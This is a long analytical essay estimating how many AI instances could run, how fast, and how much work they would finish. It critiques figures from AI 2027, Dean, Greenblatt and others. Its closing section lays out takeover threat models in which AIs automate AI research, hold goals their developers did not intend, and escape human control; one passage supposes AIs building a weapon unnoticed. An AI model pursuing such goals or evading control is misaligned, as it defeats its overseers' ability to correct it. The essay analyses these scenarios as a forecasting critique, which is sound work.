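Comparing whole tasks avoids the need to know how fast people think. The effective speed of an instance is how many times faster than a person it finishes a task:

effective speed = 3,600 × v / T

An instance's effective speed relative to a person is 3,600v/T, where v is the number of tokens it produces per second and T is the number it needs for a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI estimates that T for GPT-5 is between 100,000 and 1 million on METR's software tasks. At 100 tokens per second, an instance produces 360,000 tokens in an hour, so its effective speed is between 0.36 and 3.6 times a person's.

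| Tokens per second | Effective speed if an hour's work takes 1 million tokens | Effective speed if an hour's work takes 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 53 (GLM 5.3's 150, after 5-second waits) | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 150 | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| 430 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1,350 | 4.9 | 49 |

The table applies GPT-5's token counts to speeds from other models, so it shows how sensitive the result is but does not predict how any one system performs. It also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for programs or experiments to finish, which would lower all the results. Aschenbrenner's 100 times human speed is 167 tokens per second, but with GPT-5's token counts, that rate gives an effective speed of only 0.6 to 6 times human speed. To work 10,000 times as fast as a person, as in some stories about a single very fast AI, an instance would have to produce between 280,000 and 2.8 million tokens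 per second.

Working around the clock also gives an instance the factor of 4.2, so at an effective speed of 0.36 to 3.6 it can finish 1.5 to 15 employee-weeks of work in a week. *AI 2027* does not apply this factor when it equates 50 times human speed with a year passing every week. With the factor applied, each week would contain about four years of one employee's work.

An AI can also spread its extra tokens over several instances. *AI 2027* does this when it equates 200,000 instances with 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. That is four instances per coder, although a footnote gives roughly eight. On Dean's baseline, a person thinks about 48,000 tokens an hour, so GPT-5's token counts imply 2 to 21 tokens for each human one, a range that includes both four and eight. But the coder keeps its full speed only if the instances can work at the same time. If each had to wait for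 the previous one's result, the coder's speed would fall from 30 times human speed to about 7 times with four instances and about 4 times with eight.

Defenders of high speed multiples can reply that better models will need fewer tokens per task. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and its token counts may be a poor guide to its successors. At 430 tokens per second, an effective speed of 50 would require a model that does an hour's work in about 31,000 tokens. GPT-5 needs 3 to 32 times as many. Epoch AI assumes almost exactly 31,000 tokens for an hour of human thought, so Dean's figure of 50 could describe finished work as well as raw thinking speed if future AIs use tokens about as efficiently as people use words.

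GPT-5 is already more efficient than people at translation, and *AI 2027* describes a training method that could extend this efficiency to other tasks. A model first reasons at length, and its developer then trains a new model to reach the same conclusions in fewer steps. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned similarly, and *AI 2027* notes that early versions of the method have worked for years on tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding. Models of a given ability also tend to get faster. Aschenbrenner's example is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast, and performed about as well on reasoning tests.

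However, much recent progress has come from using more tokens. Stratechery treats OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as a turning point because it showed that more tokens meant better answers. Aschenbrenner also expects future models to use more tokens per task, but thinks his figure of 100 tokens per minute already allows for this. GPT-5 used 17 to 167 times that many for each minute of human work. Savings on familiar tasks may also not carry over to the tasks that matter in a takeover scenario, such as finding a new research direction or planning against an opponent, because the answers are harder to check and developers have less to train on.

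## Trading the number of instances against their speed

A company can use a fixed stock of chips to run many slow instances or a few fast ones, but it cannot maximize both count and speed at once. High total output does not mean high speed. *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* points out that a system can produce 1,000 tokens per second by computing 1,000 in parallel, even if each token takes a second. Total output also falls as instances speed up, because fast settings waste capacity.

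### Why fast instances cost more

Companies save capacity by batching, which means running many instances on the same chips so that they share each read of the model's weights. Epoch AI fitted its model of Nvidia racks to real test runs and found that the chips reach about 30 percent of their stated memory bandwidth and that each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size. With those values, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 on short texts would give each of 100 instances about 124 tokens per second, not counting the time spent processing new input. With 800 instances, each would still get about 109. Total output rises sevenfold while each instance slows by only 12 percent, so a company that kept its batches small would waste most of the rack's capacity.

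A company can make the model run faster by spreading it over more chips, and an argument that Erdil attributes to Steinhardt (2022) suggests that this should be fairly cheap. Splitting a multiplication of two tables of numbers in half along each of its three dimensions gives eight pieces, each with a quarter of the data to move. Eight times as many chips could then run the model four times as fast, at half the efficiency.

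*What will GPT-2030 look like?* describes a similar trade. It forecasts a model that works at 5 times human speed, or at 125 times if its owner pays five times as much per operation. On a fixed budget, the faster version would do a fifth as much work, 360,000 years instead of 1.8 million. Since each instance would also work 25 times as fast, the budget would cover only 1/125 as many instances.

Real systems do worse than this, partly because exchanges between chips limit the speed. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, GPT-4 reaches at most 56 tokens per second, on 173 H100s, however much its owner pays. Each exchange also carries more data as the batch grows. At 100 instances per chip, sending the data can add 16 microseconds to a fixed delay of about 7, so a provider of fast service has to use smaller batches and lose the savings from sharing. If only the fixed delays mattered, the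 top speed would cost about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting, but in practice the gap is much wider.

Small pieces of work also use chips inefficiently. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a chip runs near its full rate only if each multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer would then need at least 20 milliseconds per token, which limits it to 50 tokens per second.

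### The worked example behind *AI 2027*

Dean calculates the trade-off for 1,000 chips that he expects the leading AI company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, so its weights take 5 terabytes. Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the instances' records of their text. He assumes 20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer, and a design that shrinks the records tenfold. Each record then takes 25 gigabytes.

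One chip therefore has room for 440 instances, and 1,000 chips have room for 440,000. For every new token, a chip reads the weights and all the records, 16 terabytes in total. It can do this 45 times a second.

At the fast end, ten chips share one set of weights and serve ten instances. They read about 5.3 terabytes per token with ten times the bandwidth, so each instance gets 1,350 tokens per second, but the 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 instances. Speed rises 30-fold and the count falls 440-fold, so total output falls about 15-fold, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Anyone who combined the higher count with the higher speed would get 594 million tokens per second, 30 times what the chips produce at the slow end.

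Dean's assumptions give two formulas:

speed = 720k / (5 + 0.025b)

instances = 1,000b / k

Here k is the number of chips that share one set of weights, and b is the number of instances that those chips serve. Multiplying the formulas cancels k, so total output depends only on b. Spreading the model over more chips costs nothing here, because Dean assumes that the chips communicate without a bottleneck. The loss at the fast end comes entirely from having just ten instances to share each read. Settings between his two extremes are therefore much better value:

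| Chips per set of weights | Instances per set of weights | Total instances | Tokens per second each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 720 | 14.4 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Slowing each instance from 1,350 to 720 tokens per second lets the company run 20 times as many. The H100's delays would limit a model with this many layers to between 93 and 370 tokens per second, depending on its software and design, so both speeds require shorter delays.

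### Changing the inputs

With 200,000 tokens of context instead of 20,000, each record takes up 250 gigabytes and the chips have room for only 44,000 instances, still running at 45 tokens per second. At the fast end, speed falls only from 1,350 to 960 tokens per second, because there are few records to read. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of instances more than their speed. At 88,000 tokens, the median input in Quilici and colleagues' coding sessions, the chips would have room for 100,000 instances.

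Dean expects the model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027. If its records stayed the same size, the number of instances running at 45 tokens per second would rise by only about a third, to 600,000. The maximum speed would more than quadruple, to almost 5,800 tokens per second before accounting for any delays.

Dean's chip did not exist when he wrote, but a rack of 72 GB300s comes close to it, with 20.7 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold about 21,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. Exotic hardware is therefore needed only to reach the instance count at Dean's expected cost. He expects to pay $600,000 per chip, while 72 of the older B200s would cost $3.6 million at his prices. A single large chip might also have shorter delays than a rack.

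Memory capacity has a large effect on the number of instances. One of Dean's footnotes gives the chip 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes, or 8.6 terabytes, which would leave room for 74 instances instead of 440. Other chips in his tables imply 48 gigabytes per stack, so the footnote is probably a slip. Real hardware can be just as sensitive to memory capacity. A GB300 rack has about 50 percent more memory and processing power than a GB200 rack and the same bandwidth, but SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports up to 2.83 times the throughput, largely because the extra memory allows more efficient ways of laying out the model.

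Dean counts only the time spent reading memory. At 20 trillion operations per token, the slow setting needs 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the full peak rate of 1,000 such chips in four-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's fit suggests that chips reach about 65 percent of their peak, which would lower the speed from 45 tokens per second to 30. Adding Epoch's values for bandwidth and delay gives 13 tokens per second at the slow end and 135 at the fast end. Speculative decoding might triple the faster figure.

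Better software can improve the whole trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, a program that merges all the steps of producing a token into one continuous process, ran a model with 744 billion weights at up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server. That was about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software, and up to twice as fast at equal cost per token. *LLMs can be faster* suggests running several short chains of reasoning in parallel and keeping the best, which would use spare instances to increase speed.

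In his forecast, Dean allocates 6 percent of the company's chips to AI researchers, which amounts to 4,000 of the new chips in early 2027 and 10,000 at the end of the year. Doubling that share would double the number of researchers at any given speed. He keeps the share low because more research labour would need more computing power for experiments than the company had.

### A million instances or 600,000

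Dean's quarterly table follows his trade-off closely. For early 2027 it lists 300,000 instances at 230 tokens per second, which is exactly what 4,000 chips deliver when each set of weights uses four chips and serves 300 instances. The last quarter's figures, 600,000 instances at 430 tokens per second, also fit. With ten chips and 600 instances per set, 10,000 chips could run the 2-trillion-parameter model at 450 tokens per second if each record still takes up 25 gigabytes.

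His headline figure of a million instances at 50 times human speed is inconsistent with those records. It requires about 667 million tokens per second, compared with 258 million in the table. The 10,000 chips can read 7.2 million terabytes per second, and each token requires reading 25 gigabytes, so they could produce at most 288 million tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time.

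Smaller records would close the gap, and a model with a fifth of the parameters would normally have them because its layers would be fewer and narrower. Erdil uses a rule of thumb in which the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters. Under that rule, each record would shrink to about 9 gigabytes. Six chips could then serve 600 instances at about 667 tokens per second, and 10,000 chips could run a million instances. Dean doesn't explain the difference between the headline and the table, but he makes the headline conditional on large efficiency gains by the end of the year, while the table covers the whole quarter. The headline is therefore possible on his assumptions, but only with a more efficient model than the table requires.

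He also gives a rough 2027 average of 300,000 instances at 20 times human speed. That is close to his first-quarter figures and well below the average of all four quarters, which is 450,000 instances at about 25 times human speed.

### Which published figures fit together

Checking whether a stock of chips could run a given number of instances requires knowing how fast each instance runs. The benchmark by Artificial Analysis therefore counts the agents a system can sustain at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. Wccftech reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip but gives no speed, so the figure could be for a slow setting or a fast one.

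The table compares published pairs with Dean's for the last quarter of 2027, using his baseline of 10 words per second for human thought.

| Source | Instances | Speed multiple | N × s | Relative to Dean's quarterly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million | 0.3 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million | 0.5 |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | 0.8 |
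| Dean, quarterly table | 600,000 | 32 | 19 million | 1 |
| Dean, headline | 1 million | 50 | 50 million | 2.6 |
| Amodei, lower speed | 50 million | 10 | 500 million | 26 |
| Amodei, higher speed | 50 million | 100 | 5 billion | 260 |

Both pairs of instance count and speed from *AI 2027* fit within the bandwidth that Dean allots for their quarters, though the March pair is a tight fit. AI 2027's *Footnotes* put the model at roughly 10 trillion parameters. At that size, running 200,000 instances at 30 times human speed would use the full peak arithmetic rate of 4,000 chips.

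Greenblatt and Lifland's 2 million H100s have the same total bandwidth as Dean's 10,000 chips, so their total output is also feasible. But H100s could not run a large model at 667 tokens per second. Their combination of instance count and speed is possible only if "H100" means a unit of computing power and the actual chips are faster than H100s.

Amodei's population of 50 million needs far more hardware than Dean allocates to AI researchers. If the leading company used all its chips for inference, and all of them were as good as the new chips, Dean's figures would scale up to an N × s of 320 to 830 million. That is enough to run 50 million instances at or near ten times human speed. Running them at a hundred times human speed would take at least six times as many chips as the company has, so combining Amodei's largest population with his description of AIs as hundreds of times faster than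 people multiplies two maximum values.

A reader could make the same mistake with the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AIs take over. *AI 2027* supposes in one footnote that instances run at an average of 200 times human speed, and in another, about the pace of industrial conversion, it mentions a million superintelligences. Together these give N × s = 200 million, which would take between a quarter and three fifths of the company's chips at the end of 2027. The speed is harder to achieve. On Dean's baseline, 200 times human speed is 2,667 tokens per second. That is about 11 times the maximum of 234 that the simplified version of Erdil's model gives for Llama 3 70B on H100s, and adding chips would not close the gap.

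## How much more gets done when instances are added or sped up

Finished work grows less than proportionally with the number of instances or their speed. Extra instances duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, and extra speed does not shorten the time a job spends waiting. A tenfold cut in either number or speed therefore reduces output by less than the nine tenths that proportional scaling would imply.

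### Diminishing returns to numbers

Economists often model the first effect with a power law:

output ∝ N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures parallel returns. At λ = 1, doubling the number of workers doubles output, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing. The table shows the factor by which output falls when a scenario loses most of its instances.

| λ | A tenth of the instances | A hundredth | A thousandth |
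|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

A low λ makes a scenario less sensitive to errors in the instance count. If λ is 0.3, a forecaster who overestimates the count a thousandfold overestimates output only eightfold. But a low λ also means that most of the instances were adding little output.

The exponent λ depends on the task. It is close to 1 for translating a thousand unrelated documents, because no translator has to wait for another. People on a joint project have to talk to each other, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's 1975 law that the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. A company of 4,000 contains about 8 million pairs of people, and one of 200,000 contains about 20 billion. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by passing information through managers, which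 loses some of the detail.

For AI, the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for swarms, groups of agents that work on one task in parallel. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore produced half as many tokens as the single agent and could in theory finish in half the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. More generally, ten times as many agents do as well as one agent with three to five times as many tokens, so λ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If that held across three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold cut in instances would reduce the work done by a factor of 27 to 125.

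Ord's comparison also implies that having ten times as many instances is worth only as much as running them three to five times as fast, since an instance that runs ten times as fast produces ten times as many tokens in the same period. This changes which setting is best for the 1,000 chips in Dean's worked example. The table scores each setting by N^λ × s, relative to the slowest one.

| Instances | Tokens per second each | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
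|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 720 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The slowest setting is best only if λ is 1. At the lower values, 20,000 fairly fast instances get the most done if the chips can reach 720 tokens per second and the instances rarely wait for anything else.

The advantage of speed may shrink on very long tasks. Ord points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, can attend to at most a million tokens at once. Beyond that it has to compress its earlier text, and he guesses that further thinking then helps less. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* explains that working in parallel also saves memory. An agent that does five separate subtasks in order still keeps its record of the first four when it reaches the fifth, whereas five agents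 would each keep only their own.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Speed has a limit of its own, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of a job takes the same time however fast the worker thinks, then thinking s times as fast speeds up the whole job by

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

| Share that cannot be hurried | 10 times human speed | 50 times | 500 times | Upper limit |
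|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 34 | 83 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effect of a cut in speed therefore depends on the starting speed. Suppose a tenth of the work cannot be hurried and a scenario assumes 500 times human speed. A tenfold cut lowers the overall speedup only from 9.8 to 8.5. A hundredfold cut lowers it to 3.6, and after a thousandfold cut the AI takes almost twice as long as a person.

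Amdahl's 1967 argument was about adding processors, but it also applies to adding instances. More instances shorten only the thinking that can be split up, while more speed also shortens the thinking that has to happen in order. Neither shortens the wait for an experiment to finish or for a person to reply. For example, suppose a job is 10 percent waiting, 30 percent thinking in sequence and 60 percent thinking that splits perfectly. Ten instances finish it 2.2 times as fast as one, while a single instance at ten times the speed finishes it 5.3 times as fast. Ten instances at ten times the speed finish it only 7.4 times as fast, although N × s (the number of instances times their speed) is a hundred times higher.

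These limits apply to finishing one fixed job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts them with Gustafson's 1988 point that extra capacity can go into solving a larger problem instead of getting a faster answer. AIs waiting for one experiment can start work on another, so their total output can keep growing after each project has reached its top speed. A scenario in which the AIs must finish one particular weapon before anyone notices is therefore limited more by Amdahl's law than one in which they run thousands of businesses.

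### A ceiling on useful researchers

A power law has no upper limit, so with enough workers it allows any rate of progress. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible for research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the limit depends on their tools as well as their number.

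Duplicating work is also less useful in research than in production. A second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, while a second factory that builds the same robots produces another batch of them.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Useful effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

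useful effort = min(R, P)

R is the research effort available, and P is the most that current parallelization technology can absorb. Capping useful effort at P gives a different pattern of breaking points from a power law. If a company has 200,000 AI researchers but can use only 20,000, a tenfold cut in their number does not reduce useful effort. A hundredfold cut leaves a tenth of it, and a thousandfold cut leaves a hundredth.

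The order in which a task's steps must be done can limit how much adding agents speeds it up. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. A coordinator assigns agents to the steps that are ready, and any agents left over sit idle. If a task has 1,000 equally long steps and its longest chain of dependent steps has 100, no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent. Faster agents can exceed that limit because they shorten every step in the chain.

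Trammell sees two such bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that some computations in training runs and other experiments have to wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together.

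Trammell expects AI teams to coordinate much better than people do. New instances can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, without years of education or on-the-job training, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. They will presumably not leave to found competitors. A serious weakness of today's instances is that they share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. But he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Switching from people to AIs could therefore produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling.

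The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling keeps rising. Trammell distinguishes three cases for AI research that improves the AIs doing it. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and progress can explode as in standard models. If parallelization technology improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

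The model does not estimate the ceiling. It is compatible with a limit of 10,000 researchers or 10 billion, and only the first would matter to a scenario with 200,000. Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Fixing the period matters because ideas also get harder to find as research advances, and that effect would otherwise look like a failure of large teams. He also suggests looking back at past improvements and asking which ones researchers could have found simultaneously and which depended on earlier ones.

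### The slow-company argument

Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of three imaginary companies is a reason to expect a high ceiling on the gains. They argue that if a company would progress much more slowly with fewer staff and less time, it should progress much faster with more of both. Greenblatt guesses that the automated company, with fifty times the staff and fifty times the working time of the ordinary one, would get a twentyfold gain. That guess already allows for steeply diminishing returns, since he sets λ at about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees but at only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

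With an exponent of 0.3, fifty times the staff yields only 3.2 times the progress. The remaining factor of about 6 has to come from the researchers' speed and quality. If all of it came from running 50 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that about 14 percent of the research cannot be sped up. If some of it came from better researchers, that percentage would be higher.

The same exponents give estimates for fewer researchers, if the effect of numbers multiplies the other effects. With 20,000 researchers instead of 200,000, the automated company would progress about 10 times as fast as the ordinary one, and with 2,000, about 4 times as fast. With 200, it would be slightly slower than the ordinary company, despite its researchers' speed and talent.

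The figure of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, and some credit for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker models. The researchers would therefore need to think only about 17 times as fast as people, at most. The argument also doesn't give them fifty years of computing. The company could do a five-year training run on 50,000 H100s only if it could fit the run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million.

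One objection is that AI companies already balance what they spend on staff against what they spend on chips. Having much less research labour might slow progress, but having much more might not help much, just as a hundred times more water would do little for a wheat farmer with a fixed amount of land. Greenblatt replies that the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, so researchers have made progress with very different mixtures of labour and computing power. A sceptic can answer that the scarce input was always experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than computing power as such. The number of these experiments has grown much less, because the leading models have grown too.

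Greenblatt also grants that giving the slow company only one week probably handicaps it more than the comparison requires, since people need time to start a project and switch between tasks. His main defence is a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose best researchers match our median, and who own as many chips as we do. A general argument that faster and better researchers add little would apply equally when the aliens are compared with us, so it would be wrong if our ordinary company outpaces theirs. The thought experiment cannot rule out that returns run out near today's level, though, and Greenblatt accepts that experiments could settle the matter.

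### What teams of AI agents achieve

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers. In the others, the agents worked under a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent. The table shows how the average success rates of the best and worst kinds of team differed from that of a single agent.

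| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81 percent | +57 percent |
| Web research | +9 percent | −35 percent |
| Office tasks | +6 percent | −11 percent |
| Command-line tasks | +2 percent | −19 percent |
| Repairing software | −2 percent | −15 percent |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39 percent | −70 percent |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can research the news while another researches company filings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

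Mistakes also spread in teams. The researchers estimate that errors led to 17.2 times as much extra work when agents worked independently, but 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their results. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent could already do more than 45 percent of the tasks.

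Because the budgets were equal, this is a fair test of whether to split a fixed amount of computation, but a weaker test of a takeover scenario, where more instances usually come with more chips. A well-run team with spare capacity could assign the Minecraft wall to one member and do no worse than a single agent. The AI models tested were also from 2025 or earlier, and the study's statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

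Training can improve how a team of agents is organised. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 to run a swarm of agents. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that this training changed only the coordinating agent and left the agents under it fixed. Moonshot's swarm finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. That speedup implies a λ of 0.65 if ten agents worked at once, or 0.33 if a hundred did.

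Doubleword then tried the same arrangement on a large collection of files. Its swarm used 5.6 million tokens, only 2.3 times the minimum for reading every file once, because the coordinator gave each file to a single worker and received only that worker's conclusions. Mollick (2026) had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise groups of agents, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* he concluded that he had been wrong and that AI could learn this too.

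Results for software are less impressive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Larger teams might still finish sooner, since token use measures cost rather than time. At the coding company Cursor, a large swarm of agents built a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin says the browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

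In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, the programmer Khailo (2026) reports that his output rose from about 14,000 lines of code a month by hand to more than 70,000 with four agents. With eight, he puts it at only 67,000. He directed every agent himself, a constraint that AIs acting without people would not have.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest swarm of AI agents to produce a famous result solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem worth $1 million, for OpenAI in September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, along with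 a version that a computer can check.

The 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. One agent might have finished sooner than that, because some of the 10,000 probably repeated one another's work. If λ is 0.5, one agent would have needed about a year and ten agents about four months. Ten agents would have needed a month if λ is 0.3 and about 15 months if it is 0.7. Finding out which value of λ is right would require running the same system with fewer agents.

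Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that formal verification took another 17 hours after the search. Even an instant search would therefore have made the whole project only about six times faster, unless OpenAI also sped up verification.

The swarm's starting point is also disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports an allegation by researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their work. The proof is correct either way, but if a crucial idea came from outside, the run is better evidence that adding instances helps complete a proof than that it helps find the key idea.

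### From a hundred agents to a billion

All these estimates assume that ten agents would have found the proof eventually. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that more agents solve many problems faster. But he argues that they add much less to what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems, and that these gains in intelligence shrink quickly and may stop altogether. On this view, the quality of the underlying model made the Navier–Stokes proof possible, and the swarm mainly found it sooner.

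Naam also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. As a power law, that gives an exponent of about 0.1, far below Ord's estimate. But the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the returns from running more instances in parallel. Experiments need chips, so a shortage of computing power could have kept the number of experiments almost flat. Researchers may also have spent tokens on choosing better experiments, which a count of experiments would miss.

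Naam's main evidence is two charts that compare measured gains from adding agents with the gains that models of an intelligence explosion assume. The first chart goes up to 100 agents and shows a clear gap. The second extends the curves to a billion agents, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the measured ones would be. The second chart uses each curve's own gain from one to ten agents as the unit, and the table does the same for four simple curves.

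| Curve | Gain at 10 agents | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain for every tenfold increase | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Power law, λ = 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 500 |
| Power law, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 15,000 |
| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 500,000 |

The largest gain is three times the smallest at 100 agents and more than 50,000 times the smallest at a billion, so nearly all of the gap in the second chart comes from the seven orders of magnitude between them. An error of 0.1 in λ changes the result at a billion agents by a factor of 8. The models that Naam criticises share this weakness equally, since they too extend a power law far beyond any observed team. Trammell's ceiling is a reason to think that the curve must flatten somewhere, but it doesn't show where.

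Part of the gap may also come from comparing different quantities. A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, and scores usually rise more slowly as a model spends more tokens. Ten times as many agents could be worth three to five times the tokens, as Ord found, and still add only a few points to the score. Models of AI research use λ for the amount of effective research labour, which has no maximum.

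Naam acknowledges that the data are sparse and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the returns. His argument is a serious problem for a takeover scenario in which a million instances reach ideas that no single instance could reach with more time, but it does little to weaken one that needs many ordinary jobs done quickly.

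## Takeover that begins with automated AI research

Many takeover scenarios start inside an AI company whose AIs take over the work of improving AI. Progress becomes too fast for people to follow, and the company ends up with a system it cannot control. The argument has five premises:

1. AIs can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Enough of them run fast enough to speed up that work greatly.
3. Their improvements make them better researchers, and within months the company has AI far more capable than any person.
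4. That AI has goals its developers did not intend.
5. Nobody can stop it.

Only the second premise directly requires a large number of instances (N) and a high speed (s). The first depends on quality, since a million instances that choose bad experiments would not be doing the work of researchers. N and s affect the "within months" part of the third, but whether the improvements keep feeding back depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder. The fourth could be true of a single slow instance. The fifth depends partly on speed, because people need time to notice a problem and act.

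### From 1.5 to 2,000

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research. The table shows how the progress multiplier rises. The last figure comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story.

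| Date in the story | Instances and speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 at high speed | 10 |
| August 2027 | not given | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 |
| December 2027 | not given | 2,000 |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which the AI Futures Project credits with about half of recent AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the story, so a multiplier of 4 only about doubles the overall pace.

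In March, the 200,000 instances of a model called Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. The company had roughly 3,000 employees a year earlier. The multiplier is still only 4, because faster coding does little to improve the choice of experiments or shorten the wait for their results. The rise to 50 by September comes mostly from a new model, Agent-4, which is a better AI researcher than any person even when it runs at human speed.

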